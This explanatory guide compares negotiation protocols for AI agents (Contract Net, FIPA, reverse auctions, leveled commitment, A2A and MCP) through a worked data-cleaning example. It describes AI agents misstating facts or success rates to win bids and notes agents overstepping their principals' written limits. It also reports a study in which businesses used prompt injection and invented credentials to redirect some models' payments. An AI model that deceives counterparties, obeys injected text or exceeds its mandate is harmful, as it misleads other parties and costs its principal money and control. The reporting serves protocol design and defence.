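# Negotiation protocols for AI agents: Contract Net, auctions, deadline bargaining and resource splitting compared

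## What it takes to let an AI agent negotiate for you

Automated negotiation uses computer programs to reach agreements for the people or organisations that run them. The programs exchange offers or bids under fixed rules until they settle on terms or stop without a deal. In the newest systems, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes the messages and chooses the offers.

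The rules have roots in computing and economics. Reid Smith introduced the Contract Net Protocol in 1980 for distributed computing, where many machines share a workload. Huang, Sheriff and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)*, credit it with the basic pattern for allocating tasks by bidding, in which one program announces a job, others bid for it, and the first program awards it. By then, economists had studied auctions and bargaining for decades using game theory, the mathematical study of self-interested parties whose results depend on one another's choices. Game theory goes back to a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin joined the two fields in *Rules of Encounter* (1994), which covers the rules a designer should impose on programs that each serve a different owner. Jennings, Faratin and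 colleagues (2001) set out a common framework for the subject in *Automated Negotiation*.

### The parties, the job and the surplus

A principal is the person or organisation an agent negotiates for. Jennings and colleagues, following the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, define an agent as a self-contained computer system that acts flexibly and on its own, in some environment, to meet the objectives its designers gave it. A language-model agent is one in which a large language model chooses the messages, offers or bids.

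In the running example, a company wants a data set cleaned, and the clean data are worth 120 to it. Its agent can give the job to any of three contractors, each with its own agent. The work would cost the contractors 40, 70 and 85 respectively. Each contractor knows its own cost, but everyone else knows only that it lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The contractor with a cost of 40 can therefore work out that each rival has a 60% chance of having a higher cost, which gives it a 36% chance of being the cheapest of the three. For the contractor with a cost of 85, that chance is about 2%.

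A reservation value is the worst price a party would still accept. The buyer's is 120, and the contractors' are 40, 70 and 85. It depends on the party's outside option, which is what the party gets if the talks fail. Here the buyer would go without clean data and the contractors would stay idle, so every outside option is worth nothing. If a fourth firm outside the negotiation had already offered to do the same work for 90, the buyer could gain 30 by hiring that firm, so its reservation value would drop from 120 to 90.

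The surplus is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. It is 80 with the cheapest contractor, 50 with the second and 35 with the third. Its size depends only on who does the work, and the price only divides it. With the cheapest contractor, a price of 60 gives the buyer 60 and the contractor 20, while a price of 100 gives the buyer 20 and the contractor 60. A principal therefore has to worry separately about whether the right contractor gets the job and about their own share of the surplus.

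In an auction to buy a service, the sellers bid and the lowest bid wins. This is called a reverse auction because in the more familiar kind, a sale, buyers bid and the highest bid wins. Bidders in either kind can shade their bids, which means bidding away from their true figure to keep a profit. A buyer in a sale shades by offering less than the object is worth to it, while a contractor in a reverse auction shades by asking for more than its cost.

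### Rules and skill

A negotiation protocol is the set of rules that determine who may send what message and when, how the negotiation ends, and what the parties then owe. A strategy is how a participant chooses its moves within those rules. Jennings and colleagues keep the two apart, and an example they take from Rosenschein and Zlotkin shows why.

In the monotonic concession protocol, two agents each make a proposal in every round. If the proposals overlap, they have a deal. If not, each agent may concede something or repeat its last proposal, and the talks end without a deal if neither concedes in a round. These rules allow many strategies. Suppose the buyer's agent negotiates only with the cheapest contractor, and the buyer proposes 60 while the contractor proposes 110. A contractor that repeats 110 in every round gets that price if the buyer keeps conceding. If the buyer also refuses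 to concede, both lose the whole surplus of 80.

The Zeuthen strategy is a more careful way to negotiate under the same rules. Each side calculates what share of the gain from its own proposal it would lose by accepting the other's. The buyer would gain 60 at its own price and 10 at the contractor's, so it would lose 50 out of 60, or 83%. The contractor would gain 70 at its own price and 20 at the buyer's, so it would lose 50 out of 70, or 71%. The side with the smaller share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it should concede just enough that the other side must concede next. Here the contractor has to lower its price to slightly under 100. If both continue this way, they meet at about 80, halfway between their reservation values.

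Two agents that both follow the Zeuthen strategy always reach a deal that neither could improve on except at the other's expense. But Jennings and colleagues point out that an agent can gain by departing from the strategy at the last step, and that it takes a great deal of computation when there are many possible deals. The strategy also requires both sides' reservation values, but in the running case the contractor's cost is private.

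Negotiating skill matters much less under other protocols. In some auctions, a bidder's best strategy is to bid up to its true reservation value, and cleverer reasoning gains it nothing more. Where the rules don't determine the best strategy, Jennings and colleagues expect the agent with the better reasoning to get the larger reward. The choice of protocol therefore also determines how much the principal has to rely on its agent's skill, and how much it could lose to a more skilled opponent.

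### What a principal should check

| Property | Meaning | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The outcome has the largest total value that the participants could reach together | The contractor with a cost of 40 gets the job; giving it to the one with a cost of 70 wastes 30 |
| Individual rationality | Nobody ends up worse off than with no deal | Any price from 40 to 120 passes for the cheapest contractor; at 35 it would lose 5 |
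| Strategy-proofness | Reporting one's true value is best whatever the others do | A rule that pays the winner its own bid fails, since a contractor that bids its cost of 40 earns nothing |
| Simplicity for the participant | A participant can find its best move with little calculation | "Stay in while the posted price is above 40" is simple; guessing how far to bid above 40 is not |
| Privacy of the reservation value | Taking part does not force a party to reveal its worst acceptable price | A lone contractor that learns of the ceiling of 120 can ask for 119 |
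| Certain termination | The negotiation ends after a limited time, with or without a deal | Bidding closes at a stated hour, and the buyer then awards the job or cancels it |
| Binding commitment | An acceptance creates an obligation, with a known consequence for breaking it | A contractor that wins at 60 cannot ask for 90 once its rivals have left |
| Resistance to collusion and manipulation | Secret agreements and deceptive messages bring little gain | If two contractors arrange to bid 119 and the third 118, the buyer keeps 2 of the surplus of 80 |
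| Auditable record | An outsider can reconstruct what happened and why | The log holds the three bids, their times and the rule that picked the winner |
| Staying within the mandate | The agent agrees only to what its principal has authorised | The agent may buy this one job, for 120 at most, before the deadline |

Efficiency, individual rationality, strategy-proofness and simplicity are concepts from mechanism design, the part of game theory that starts from a desired result and looks for rules that produce it. Strategy-proofness is a stronger requirement than Nash equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is the best reply to the strategies of the others. In a strategy-proof protocol, honesty must remain the best strategy even when the others play badly or oddly.

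Jennings and colleagues also list guaranteed success, meaning that the parties are certain to agree eventually, as a desirable property. A principal should want only a guarantee that the negotiation will end, with or without a deal. In the running case, every possible cost is below 120, so some deal is always worth making. If the buyer's ceiling were 30, all three contractors would cost more than that, and the right outcome would be to stop without a deal.

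Proofs of such properties hold only for the exact rules and assumptions behind them. Jennings and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore as saying that a small change in the rules can invalidate the conclusion. Suppose a buyer runs a strategy-proof auction and then adds a round of haggling with the winner. A contractor that honestly bid 40 has now revealed the lowest price it will accept, so bidding honestly is no longer its best strategy. The theory also assumes that each party can put a number on every outcome, which is easy when only the price is open but much harder when the parties also negotiate delivery dates and error rates.

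Some of these properties conflict. Publishing every bid helps an auditor, but it also lets colluding contractors check that none of them has undercut the agreed price. A complete log of the buyer's side would contain the ceiling of 120, which the contractors must never see.

Manipulation deserves more attention with language-model agents than it did in 2001. Jennings and colleagues described agents that back their proposals with threats, promises of reward or appeals, and warned that recipients must judge the credibility of these arguments because they might be untrue. They expected such agents to remain a small class because arguing takes extra work. It takes a language-model agent little extra work, because it can already write sentences. The contractor's agent can add to its bid of 110 a claim that both rivals have dropped out, which the buyer's agent may be unable to check.

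Huang and colleagues propose a ten-step protocol for commitment and record-keeping. The chosen provider signs a binding that names both agents, the services, the terms and the quality guarantees. After the work, the requester confirms or aborts, and the last step writes entries to an audit log. They support the design with a security analysis and a worked example about translating documents, but no record of commercial use. A signature can prove only who agreed to what, so a court, a platform or the holder of a deposit still has to make a defaulting contractor pay.

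Unlike the rest, the mandate binds an agent to its own principal. No auction rule stops a buyer's agent from accepting a price of 125 when its principal has set a lower limit. In 2001 Jennings and colleagues found virtually no work on how a user could instruct an agent to negotiate, including what attitude to take, how much to decide alone and what to leave open. Language models have made instructing an agent easy, because the principal can type the instructions, but agents sometimes overstep written limits.

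### What A2A and MCP standardise

Before agents from different companies can bid or bargain, they have to find each other and exchange messages. Two open standards deal with this. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to outside tools, data and applications (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026). Google announced the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), A2A covers communication between agents across organisational boundaries, while MCP covers an agent's connection to its own tools and data.

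*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes the exchange in steps that fit the running case well. The buyer's agent first fetches each contractor's Agent Card, a structured file, usually at a fixed web address, that lists the agent's skills, its endpoints and how to log in. It then sends a message describing the job. The contractor's agent either answers directly or opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a state such as "submitted", "working", "input required" or "completed". The contractor's agent may also use MCP to consult its own calendar or cost calculator. The buyer's agent doesn't see this, because A2A treats the other agent as opaque, meaning that its reasoning, memory and tools stay hidden. This helps keep the contractor's cost of 40 private, though A2A doesn't prevent the contractor's agent from revealing it in a message.

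Rijo describes the "input required" pause as the place for a negotiation or an approval in the middle of a job. A task that has reached "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected" accepts no further messages. If a contractor's agent rejects the task at a price of 50, the buyer's agent must open a new task to offer 60, though it can link the two with a shared context identifier. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, writes that a request blocks by default until the task ends or pauses. If bids close at a fixed hour, an agent that approaches three contractors one after another could run out of time waiting for the first.

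According to Rijo, the stable version of A2A in November 2026 was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that over 150 organisations back the project and that it has been accepted into the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that also houses MCP. The figure of 150, which the Linux Foundation had already given in April, counts supporters, not transactions. The best-described uses are also quite different from bargaining. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei's phone assistant hands tasks to agents inside apps, and how assistants start messages and calls in WeChat.

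The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. The project, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a lower figure, "400M", and lists over 950 servers in Claude's directory. Automated systems download these kits repeatedly, so neither download figure is a count of users. The new version drops sessions, so each request stands alone. A company that offers its bidding procedure as an MCP tool must therefore store the standing offers itself and give the agent a reference to pass back with each call. A tool can still pause partway through to ask for confirmation, which is a natural point to show a human the price.

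### What the standards leave open

Neither standard contains a rule for choosing a winner or setting a price. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses the word "negotiate" for agreeing on the form of the exchange: text, files or structured data. A buyer's agent can comply fully with A2A and still give the job to the contractor with a cost of 85, at a price of 118, which loses 45 of the possible surplus and leaves its principal with 2.

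Agents also need to agree on what their messages mean. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 agent protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* and found that most have mature support for delivering and formatting messages, but little for clarifying a request or verifying a result. MCP and A2A ensure that a message is well formed, but not that agents interpret it the same way. If one contractor takes "cleaning" to include removing duplicate records and another does not, their bids of 75 and 60 are prices for different jobs, and the lower one may be the worse offer.

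A2A also does not ensure that contractors describe their skills honestly. Huang and colleagues complained in 2025 that the protocol did not address the discovery and verification of capabilities. Version 1.0 uses Agent Cards for discovery, but the complaint about verification still applies. That version added signed cards, which let a client confirm whose card it is reading, but the contractor still writes its own list of skills.

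It can also be unclear who an agent is acting for. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, moved three agents of their internal assistant behind A2A. They report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough about the origin of an answer for a second person to check it, though they would choose A2A again. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), authorisation still depends on a person approving access in a browser. MCP's August 2026 roadmap prioritises agents that act for an absent user, such as one that negotiates while its principal is asleep, and agents that pass narrower authority to sub-agents.

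Work on consent has gone furthest in payments. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A into commerce with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which handles payment authorisation while shopping and merchant agents discuss products and prices over A2A. The Linux Foundation counts more than 60 organisations supporting AP2 and describes "mandates" that can capture cryptographic evidence of a user's consent to a purchase. In the running case, such evidence could settle a dispute about whether the company had authorised a payment of 118, but not about whether 118 was a good price.

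## Contract Net, from announcing a task to awarding it

The Contract Net Protocol specifies how to choose a contractor, which A2A and MCP do not. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) tried it out in a simulator called CNET.

Smith's main example is a network of sensors and processors that maintains a map of vehicle traffic. Processor 25 has no sensors of its own, so it broadcasts a task announcement. The announcement describes the task, restricts bidding to nodes in area A that have a sensor, and gives the deadline for bids. Each bid must include the node's position and the name and type of each of its sensors. Node 42 replies with its position and three sensors, and processor 25 awards it a contract that names two of them. Smith calls the node with the task the manager and the node that carries it out the contractor. A contractor may also become a manager by splitting its task and awarding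 the pieces to other nodes.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, later standardized the pattern. FIPA (2002) kept Smith's sequence and added rejection messages for losing bidders.

### The messages and what they commit each side to

Suppose the contractors with costs of 40, 70 and 85 ask for 60, 80 and 95. FIPA's version then runs as follows.

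| Message | Sender | In the running case | Commitment it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | Buyer | "Clean this data set; reply by noon" | None |
| Proposal or refusal | Each contractor | Proposals at 60, 80 and 95 | Each contractor must do the job on its own terms if the buyer accepts |
| Acceptance or rejection | Buyer | Accepts 60, rejects 80 and 95 | The contractor that asked for 60 must do the job, and the other two are free |
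| Report of completion, result or failure | Winning contractor | Sends the clean data, or reports that it failed | None that FIPA defines |

The contractor commits itself before the buyer does. Its proposal is binding, and once the buyer accepts it, the contractor must do the work. The buyer may accept one proposal, several or none. Anyone who wants a final check of the price therefore has to make it before their agent sends the proposal, if they are the contractor, or the acceptance, if they are the buyer.

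The buyer's duties are vague even after it accepts a proposal. FIPA lets the buyer cancel at any point, says the interaction should then end in a way acceptable to both sides, and leaves the effects of cancelling to whoever builds the system. In Smith's version, the manager can also end a contract, and the contractor then stops work and ends any subcontracts. Neither version specifies what the buyer owes for work already done. If the buyer cancels when the contractor has spent 30 of its 40, the contractor has to rely on the terms of its proposal or on ordinary contract law.

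FIPA also lets any agent reply that it did not understand a message, and warns that this reply may end the interaction and cancel the commitments made in it. A contractor that regrets its price could misuse this reply to get out of the deal. A buyer can prevent this by stating in the call for proposals that a proposal stays binding after acceptance, even if the contractor later says it did not understand.

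The two versions treat losing and late bidders differently. Smith's manager does not notify the losers, because that would add a great many messages. But a contractor with a binding bid outstanding needs to know whether to keep its time free, so FIPA's rejection message is worth the extra traffic when the contractors are separate businesses. Smith also tolerates late bids, since the worst result in his network is a slightly poorer choice of contractor, while FIPA rejects them automatically. A commercial buyer should also reject late bids, because a contractor that replies after the deadline may have learned what its rivals bid.

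### Whom to invite

In Smith's protocol, the manager can announce a task to every node, a chosen group or a single node. If it can describe suitable contractors but doesn't know which nodes they are, it broadcasts a list of requirements, and nodes that don't meet them don't bid. If it already knows the right contractor, it can skip the announcement and award the task directly. A contractor may refuse a direct award, but not an award it has bid for.

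The running case gives a rough estimate of the value of another invitation. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the lowest cost among *n* contractors averages 100/(*n* + 1), which is 50 with one contractor, 25 with three and 20 with four. Adding a tenth contractor lowers this average by less than 1.

Extra bidders can also make a language-model agent choose worse. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which such agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for Mexican restaurants or contractors, exchanges messages with them, receives order proposals and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. An order has value to the customer only if it includes everything they asked for, and the customer's gain is that value minus the price. The researchers ran each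 experiment five times.

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, the customers' total gain fell with every model they tested. The drop was 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads agents into more conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose proposals then fill the model's context and often arrive first.

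A buyer can keep most of the benefit of competition by using ordinary software to filter contractors against fixed requirements before any reach the model. If the filter is too strict, nobody bids, and the buyer cannot tell why. Smith has the buyer request an immediate reply from each contractor saying whether it is busy, ineligible or more interested in other work. The buyer can repeat the call later for busy contractors and relax its requirements for ineligible ones. In a market, uninterested contractors may want more money.

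### How long to wait

FIPA's manager evaluates the proposals after the deadline, while Smith's manager ranks bids as they arrive and awards the contract as soon as it finds a satisfactory one. Awarding early saves time, but the result then depends on what counts as satisfactory.

Suppose the three proposals arrive in the order 95, 80, 60. A buyer's agent that accepts anything below its ceiling of 120 takes the first and gains 25. If it had waited for the third, it would have gained 60. The job also goes to the contractor with a cost of 85, which wastes 45 of the possible surplus. An agent that accepts early only at 70 or less would have waited for the proposal of 60. If that proposal had never come, it could still have taken the 80 at the deadline.

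Language-model agents seem prone to accepting a proposal too soon. In *Magentic Marketplace*, they chose the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but some of their results fall below that range. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

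Bansal and colleagues conclude that even a superior proposal would lose if it came late. Their test supports a narrower claim, because they do not report that the later proposals were better. A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. The bias does harm when the early offers are worse. The poorer results with long search lists suggest that this happens, although the researchers offer the connection only as a hypothesis. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so a buyer should repeat the test on the model it uses.

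The bias was much weaker when the options appeared side by side. In a separate test with three identical businesses in a list of search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked each about equally often. This suggests an easy remedy, which is to have ordinary code hold all proposals until the deadline and then show them to the model together. The code should also shuffle them, because the small model Qwen3-4B picked the business in third place 57.1% of the time among restaurants and 66.7% among contractors, compared with 33% for an even choice.

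*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) tested rules for how long an agent waits for offers, using a message exchange for personal agents. One agent sent calls for proposals to 5, 9 or 12 contractors. The strictest rule, High, waits for every offer. The paper defines the two looser rules, Low and Medium, inconsistently, but they include taking the first valid offer and closing after a timeout. In two-hour runs with 12 contractors, the agents completed 129 rounds under High, with an average delay of 6.0 milliseconds, and 145 under Medium, with an average delay of 8.35 milliseconds. In a 12-hour run under High, all 12 contractors answered in each of the 806 completed rounds.

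Despite the paper's name, the contractors were scripted Python programs. The delays therefore reflect the message system and exclude the time a live language model needs to write a proposal, which is usually seconds. Lorenzoni and colleagues did not measure prices or the quality of the choices, and their two-minute runs under High ended with no acceptances. Their results suggest that collecting a dozen bids is technically easy, but do not show how much better a deal a buyer gets by waiting.

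A proposal binds the contractor while the buyer decides, so a long deadline makes the contractor keep time free for a job it may not get. Some contractors will charge more for that, and others will refuse to bid and take different work.

### Scoring bids and paying for results

FIPA leaves the scoring rule to the manager. Price is the usual criterion, but the manager may also want the earliest finish or a fair spread of work. Smith's announcement states what every bid must contain, which makes bids easier to compare. For a data-cleaning task, the buyer could ask for a price, a delivery date, an error rate and whether the bidder would remove duplicate records.

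Smith's protocol has no payment rule and no defence against false bids, because its nodes are all parts of one problem solver. The nodes can still rank their options differently. In Smith's traffic example, managers prefer sensors that are well spread over the area, while sensors prefer the nearest manager, to avoid communication problems. But no sensor has an owner who would profit from a false claim about its equipment. FIPA lets a contractor include a price in its conditions, but doesn't specify when the manager pays it or what happens to the money if the job fails. If the manager pays the winner the price it bid, Contract Net becomes a sealed first-price auction with sellers as the bidders.

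Contractors with separate owners can gain by exaggerating. Suppose contractor 1, with a cost of 40, bids 60 and claims a 95% success rate when its true rate is 60%. Contractor 2, with a cost of 70, bids 80 and truthfully claims 95%. A failed job is worth nothing to the buyer and costs the contractor as much as a successful one.

If the buyer pays on award, its expected gain is the chance of success times 120, minus the price. If it believes both contractors' claims, it expects to gain 54 from contractor 1 and 34 from contractor 2, so it hires contractor 1. Because contractor 1's claim is false, the buyer gains only 12 on average, 22 less than it would have gained from contractor 2. The table uses the true success rates.

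| Average gain at the true success rates | Contractor 1 (bids 60) | Contractor 2 (bids 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, paying on award | 12 | 34 |
| Contractor, paid on award | 20 | 10 |
| Buyer, paying only on verified success | 36 | 38 |
| Contractor, paid only on verified success | −4 | 6 |

If the buyer pays only on verified success, contractor 1 can expect 60% of 60, or 36, for work that costs it 40. It will not make that bid if it knows its true success rate. Contractor 2 can expect 76 for work that costs it 70, so it still expects a profit.

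This does not fully remove the incentive to exaggerate. Contractor 1 breaks even at a price of about 67, so it can bid 70 and repeat its false claim. A buyer that believes the claim expects 47.5 from contractor 1 and 38 from contractor 2, so it hires contractor 1, but it gets only 30 on average. Requiring a deposit that the buyer keeps if the contractor fails makes the lie more expensive. With a deposit of 20, contractor 1 breaks even at 80, while contractor 2 can bid as low as 75.

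The false claim may also be an honest mistake, because a language model can misjudge its own chances of success. An agent that believes its claimed 95% will still bid 60 under payment on success. It expects to receive 57 on average for work that costs 40, but it loses 4 per job on average. The buyer gets 36, only slightly less than contractor 2 would have given it. Payment on success therefore moves most of the loss caused by an overconfident agent from the buyer to the agent's own principal, who is better placed to find and correct the error.

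Payment on success also requires a test of success that both sides accept beforehand. In FIPA's protocol, the contractor reports that the job is done, and no later step lets the buyer dispute this. But if the buyer alone decides what counts as success, it could keep the clean data and declare the job a failure. The call for proposals could specify the test, such as an error rate below 1% in 500 randomly chosen records, and a third party could run it.

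Small trial jobs help a buyer check a contractor's claim before a large award. A contractor that succeeds 95% of the time has a 77% chance of passing all of five independent trials, while one that succeeds 60% of the time has an 8% chance. The trials have to resemble the real job, and the buyer needs some assurance that the contractor won't switch to a cheaper model after winning.

Checks like these matter because contractors describe themselves, as the businesses in *Magentic Marketplace* do. Bansal and colleagues tested the effects of false or manipulative descriptions. Some businesses claimed a Michelin listing or 50,000 satisfied customers, some warned of food poisoning at their rivals, and others used prompt injection, text written to look like an instruction to the model that reads it.

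Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Prompt injections often redirected every payment by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to the manipulative business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses with invented credentials and reviews.

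The better models' resistance is encouraging, but overclaiming is a harder problem. Customers in this market asked for particular dishes and amenities, so an agent could ignore a fake award without losing information it needed. A buyer hiring a contractor needs some estimate of each bidder's success rate to compare the bids, so it cannot ignore the rates they claim.

The buyer can build its own estimate from experience. In *COALESCE*, Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025) designed a system in which a language-model agent decides whether to do a subtask itself or hire another agent, based on skills, price, delay and risk. They note that proposals from such agents are hard to evaluate because the agents' skills are often qualitative and their performance varies between attempts. Outsourcing cut costs by 41.8% on average in 239 simulations, and by 20.3% in 240 real tasks of four types, run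 with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The result on real tasks depended on epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent normally takes the option that looks best but sometimes picks another at random. Without it, the saving shrank to 1.9%. Bhatt and colleagues regard this dependence as a weakness of their decision rule. A buyer that always follows its current estimates never discovers which contractors it has underrated, so it makes sense to give a few small jobs to contractors without a record.

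### What to bid when a contractor has other work

Contract Net doesn't specify how much a contractor should bid, as Vidal notes in the lecture slides *Contract Net Task Allocation*. Smith left both the bidding and awarding decisions to the user. Sandholm's *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations* (1993) develops a formal rule for both decisions, which agents can use whether they compete or cooperate.

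The rule is based on marginal cost, the extra cost of one more job given the work a contractor already has. If *c*(*T*) is the cost of its current jobs *T*, the marginal cost of adding job *j* is *c*(*T* + *j*) − *c*(*T*). Suppose the contractor that could clean the company's data for 40 already has a similar job, which would cost 50 alone. Doing both costs 75 because many of the same scripts work for both, so the marginal cost of the company's job is only 25. If the contractor's machines were full and it had to rent more, both jobs might cost 130. The marginal cost would then be 80, and the contractor with a cost of 70 should get the job.

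A manager that could do the work itself calculates how much it would save by handing the job over. Any price between the manager's saving and the contractor's marginal cost leaves both better off. Each agent needs to know only its own costs, so companies with different aims can trade tasks without revealing their costs to one another.

Sandholm also let agents trade tasks in clusters, which allows deals that they would miss if they traded one task at a time. Suppose a haulier would save 70 by handing over either of two deliveries to the same town, or 140 by handing over both. For another haulier, either delivery alone would cost 100, but both together would cost 110. Trading the pair saves 30, although neither delivery is worth trading alone. Sandholm tested the protocol with real data in TRACONET, a system in which the dispatch centres of different companies cooperated to plan vehicle routes.

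Marginal cost is therefore the contractor's reservation value for the job. When the buyer pays the winning bid and only three contractors compete, they will normally bid above marginal cost. Vidal, however, suggests that agents could simply bid their marginal cost, arguing that competition will eventually push prices to that level.

### Overcommitment and the price of withdrawing

A contractor cannot calculate its marginal cost exactly while it is waiting to hear about its other bids. Smith's nodes can have several binding bids outstanding, and if a node wins more than one contract, CNET queues the jobs in the order the awards arrive. This slows the work somewhat in a cooperative network, but between companies the second job may miss its deadline.

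Smith considered letting contractors refuse awards, but each contract would then need at least one more message, and several refusals in a row would need many more. He also considered limiting each contractor to one outstanding bid, but the contractor would then have to sit idle until that call closed. He kept bids binding, but let only idle nodes bid and limited them to one bid at each opportunity. Language-model agents make the problem more pressing because they can answer dozens of calls in an afternoon at little cost.

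Suppose a contractor can do one job for 40, but a second in the same week would cost it 110 because it would need outside help. It bids 60 on the company's job and 60 on another buyer's, with an independent 50% chance of winning each. Half the time it wins exactly one and gains 20. A quarter of the time it wins both, receives 120 and spends 150, a loss of 30. On average it gains 2.5, compared with 10 if it bids on only one job. A careful contractor will therefore bid on only one, which leaves the other buyer with one fewer bid.

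Sandholm and Lesser, in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, proposed contracts in which each side has a set penalty and can leave at any time by paying it to the other. If the penalty is 15, the contractor that wins both jobs can keep one, drop the other and still gain 5. Bidding on both now brings it 11.25 on average, more than the 10 from a single bid.

If the contractor drops the company's job, the company collects 15 and can hire the runner-up for 80. It then gains 55 in total, instead of 60 under the original deal. The runner-up spends 70 on the job, while the first contractor would have spent 110, so the withdrawal saves 40 overall. A penalty of 20 would compensate the company in full, but the contractor would then gain nothing by making the second bid. The company can hire the runner-up at that price only if its proposal is still open. Under FIPA's rules a rejection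 releases the bidder, so the company should arrange for the runner-up to hold its price for an agreed time.

Sandholm and Lesser showed by formal analysis that leveled commitment contracts, which let a party withdraw by paying a penalty, can be worthwhile for both sides when no fully binding contract would be, even if the parties withdraw strategically. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, they explain that a party that wants to leave has a reason to wait, because the other side may withdraw first and pay the penalty. Both can therefore stay in a contract that neither wants any more.

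A low penalty also encourages contractors to keep looking for better offers after they have won a job. With a penalty of 15, a contractor that has agreed to work for 60 will leave if another buyer offers 100 for the same week, because it then gains 45 instead of 20. The company should set the penalty close to what a replacement would cost it, including any delay, and hold the money as a deposit. The contractor's principal also needs to limit the total its agent may spend on withdrawals. An agent that wins ten jobs and drops nine of them at 15 each has spent 135 to keep one job that gains it 20.

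## The rules of English, Dutch and sealed-bid auctions

Contract Net lets the buyer decide how to choose a winner and what to pay. An auction fixes both in advance, so a bidder knows how its bid will affect what it earns. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (Committee for the Prize in Economic Sciences, Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) describes four standard formats for selling a single object.

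In an English auction, bidders call out rising bids until nobody will go higher, and the last bidder wins and pays its final bid. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. The Aalsmeer flower auction in the Netherlands sells around 20 million flowers a day this way. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one hidden bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. A second-price sealed-bid auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. Economists often call this format a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, whose 1961 work founded modern auction theory.

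A buyer of services runs the same formats in reverse. The easiest English auction to program is a clock auction, in which the auctioneer posts a price that moves in small steps and each bidder chooses only whether to stay or leave. The table shows what happens in the running example if every contractor follows its best strategy.

| Reverse format | What happens | Price | Buyer's gain | Contractor 1's gain |
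|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (clock) | The price falls from 100; contractor 3 leaves at 85 and contractor 2 at 70, which ends the auction | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Second-price sealed | The contractors bid 40, 70 and 85; the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| First-price sealed | The contractors bid 60, 80 and 90; the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid | 60 | 60 | 20 |
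| Dutch | The price rises from 0 until contractor 1 accepts | 60 | 60 | 20 |

The cheapest contractor gets the job in every format, so all four are efficient here. The formats differ in how much skill bidders need and how much they have to trust the auctioneer.

### Why honest bids are best under the second-price rule

Suppose contractor 1 considers bidding 25 or 55 instead of its cost of 40. Its profit depends on the lowest bid among its rivals, which it doesn't know.

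| Lowest rival bid | Profit if it bids 25 | Profit if it bids 40 | Profit if it bids 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the lowest rival bid is 70, contractor 1 wins with any of the three bids and receives 70. If it is 50, a bid of 55 loses a job that would have made a profit of 10. If it is 30, a bid of 25 wins the job at a loss. If it is 20, all three bids lose. The honest bid of 40 does at least as well as the others in every row. The same reasoning applies to any other bid, because contractor 1's bid determines only whether it wins, while the lowest rival bid sets the price.

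The same logic applies to the reverse English auction. Contractor 1 should stay until the price falls to 40, then leave. Its rivals do the same at their own costs, so the price stops at the second-lowest cost.

Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), saw a practical advantage in this. Each bidder needs to estimate only its own value or cost and can ignore the rest of the market, which saves effort and might attract more bidders. He also considered a third-price rule and rejected it. In the running case, the winner would be paid the third-lowest bid, so contractors would bid below their costs in the hope of being paid well above them. The price would sometimes be lower than the winner's cost, and the job could go to a contractor whose cost isn't the lowest.

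### How far above cost to bid under the first-price rule

A contractor that is paid its own bid earns nothing by bidding its cost. A higher bid earns more if it wins but wins less often. How much less often depends on the rivals' bids, so no single bid is best in all cases. Vickrey therefore looked for a Nash equilibrium.

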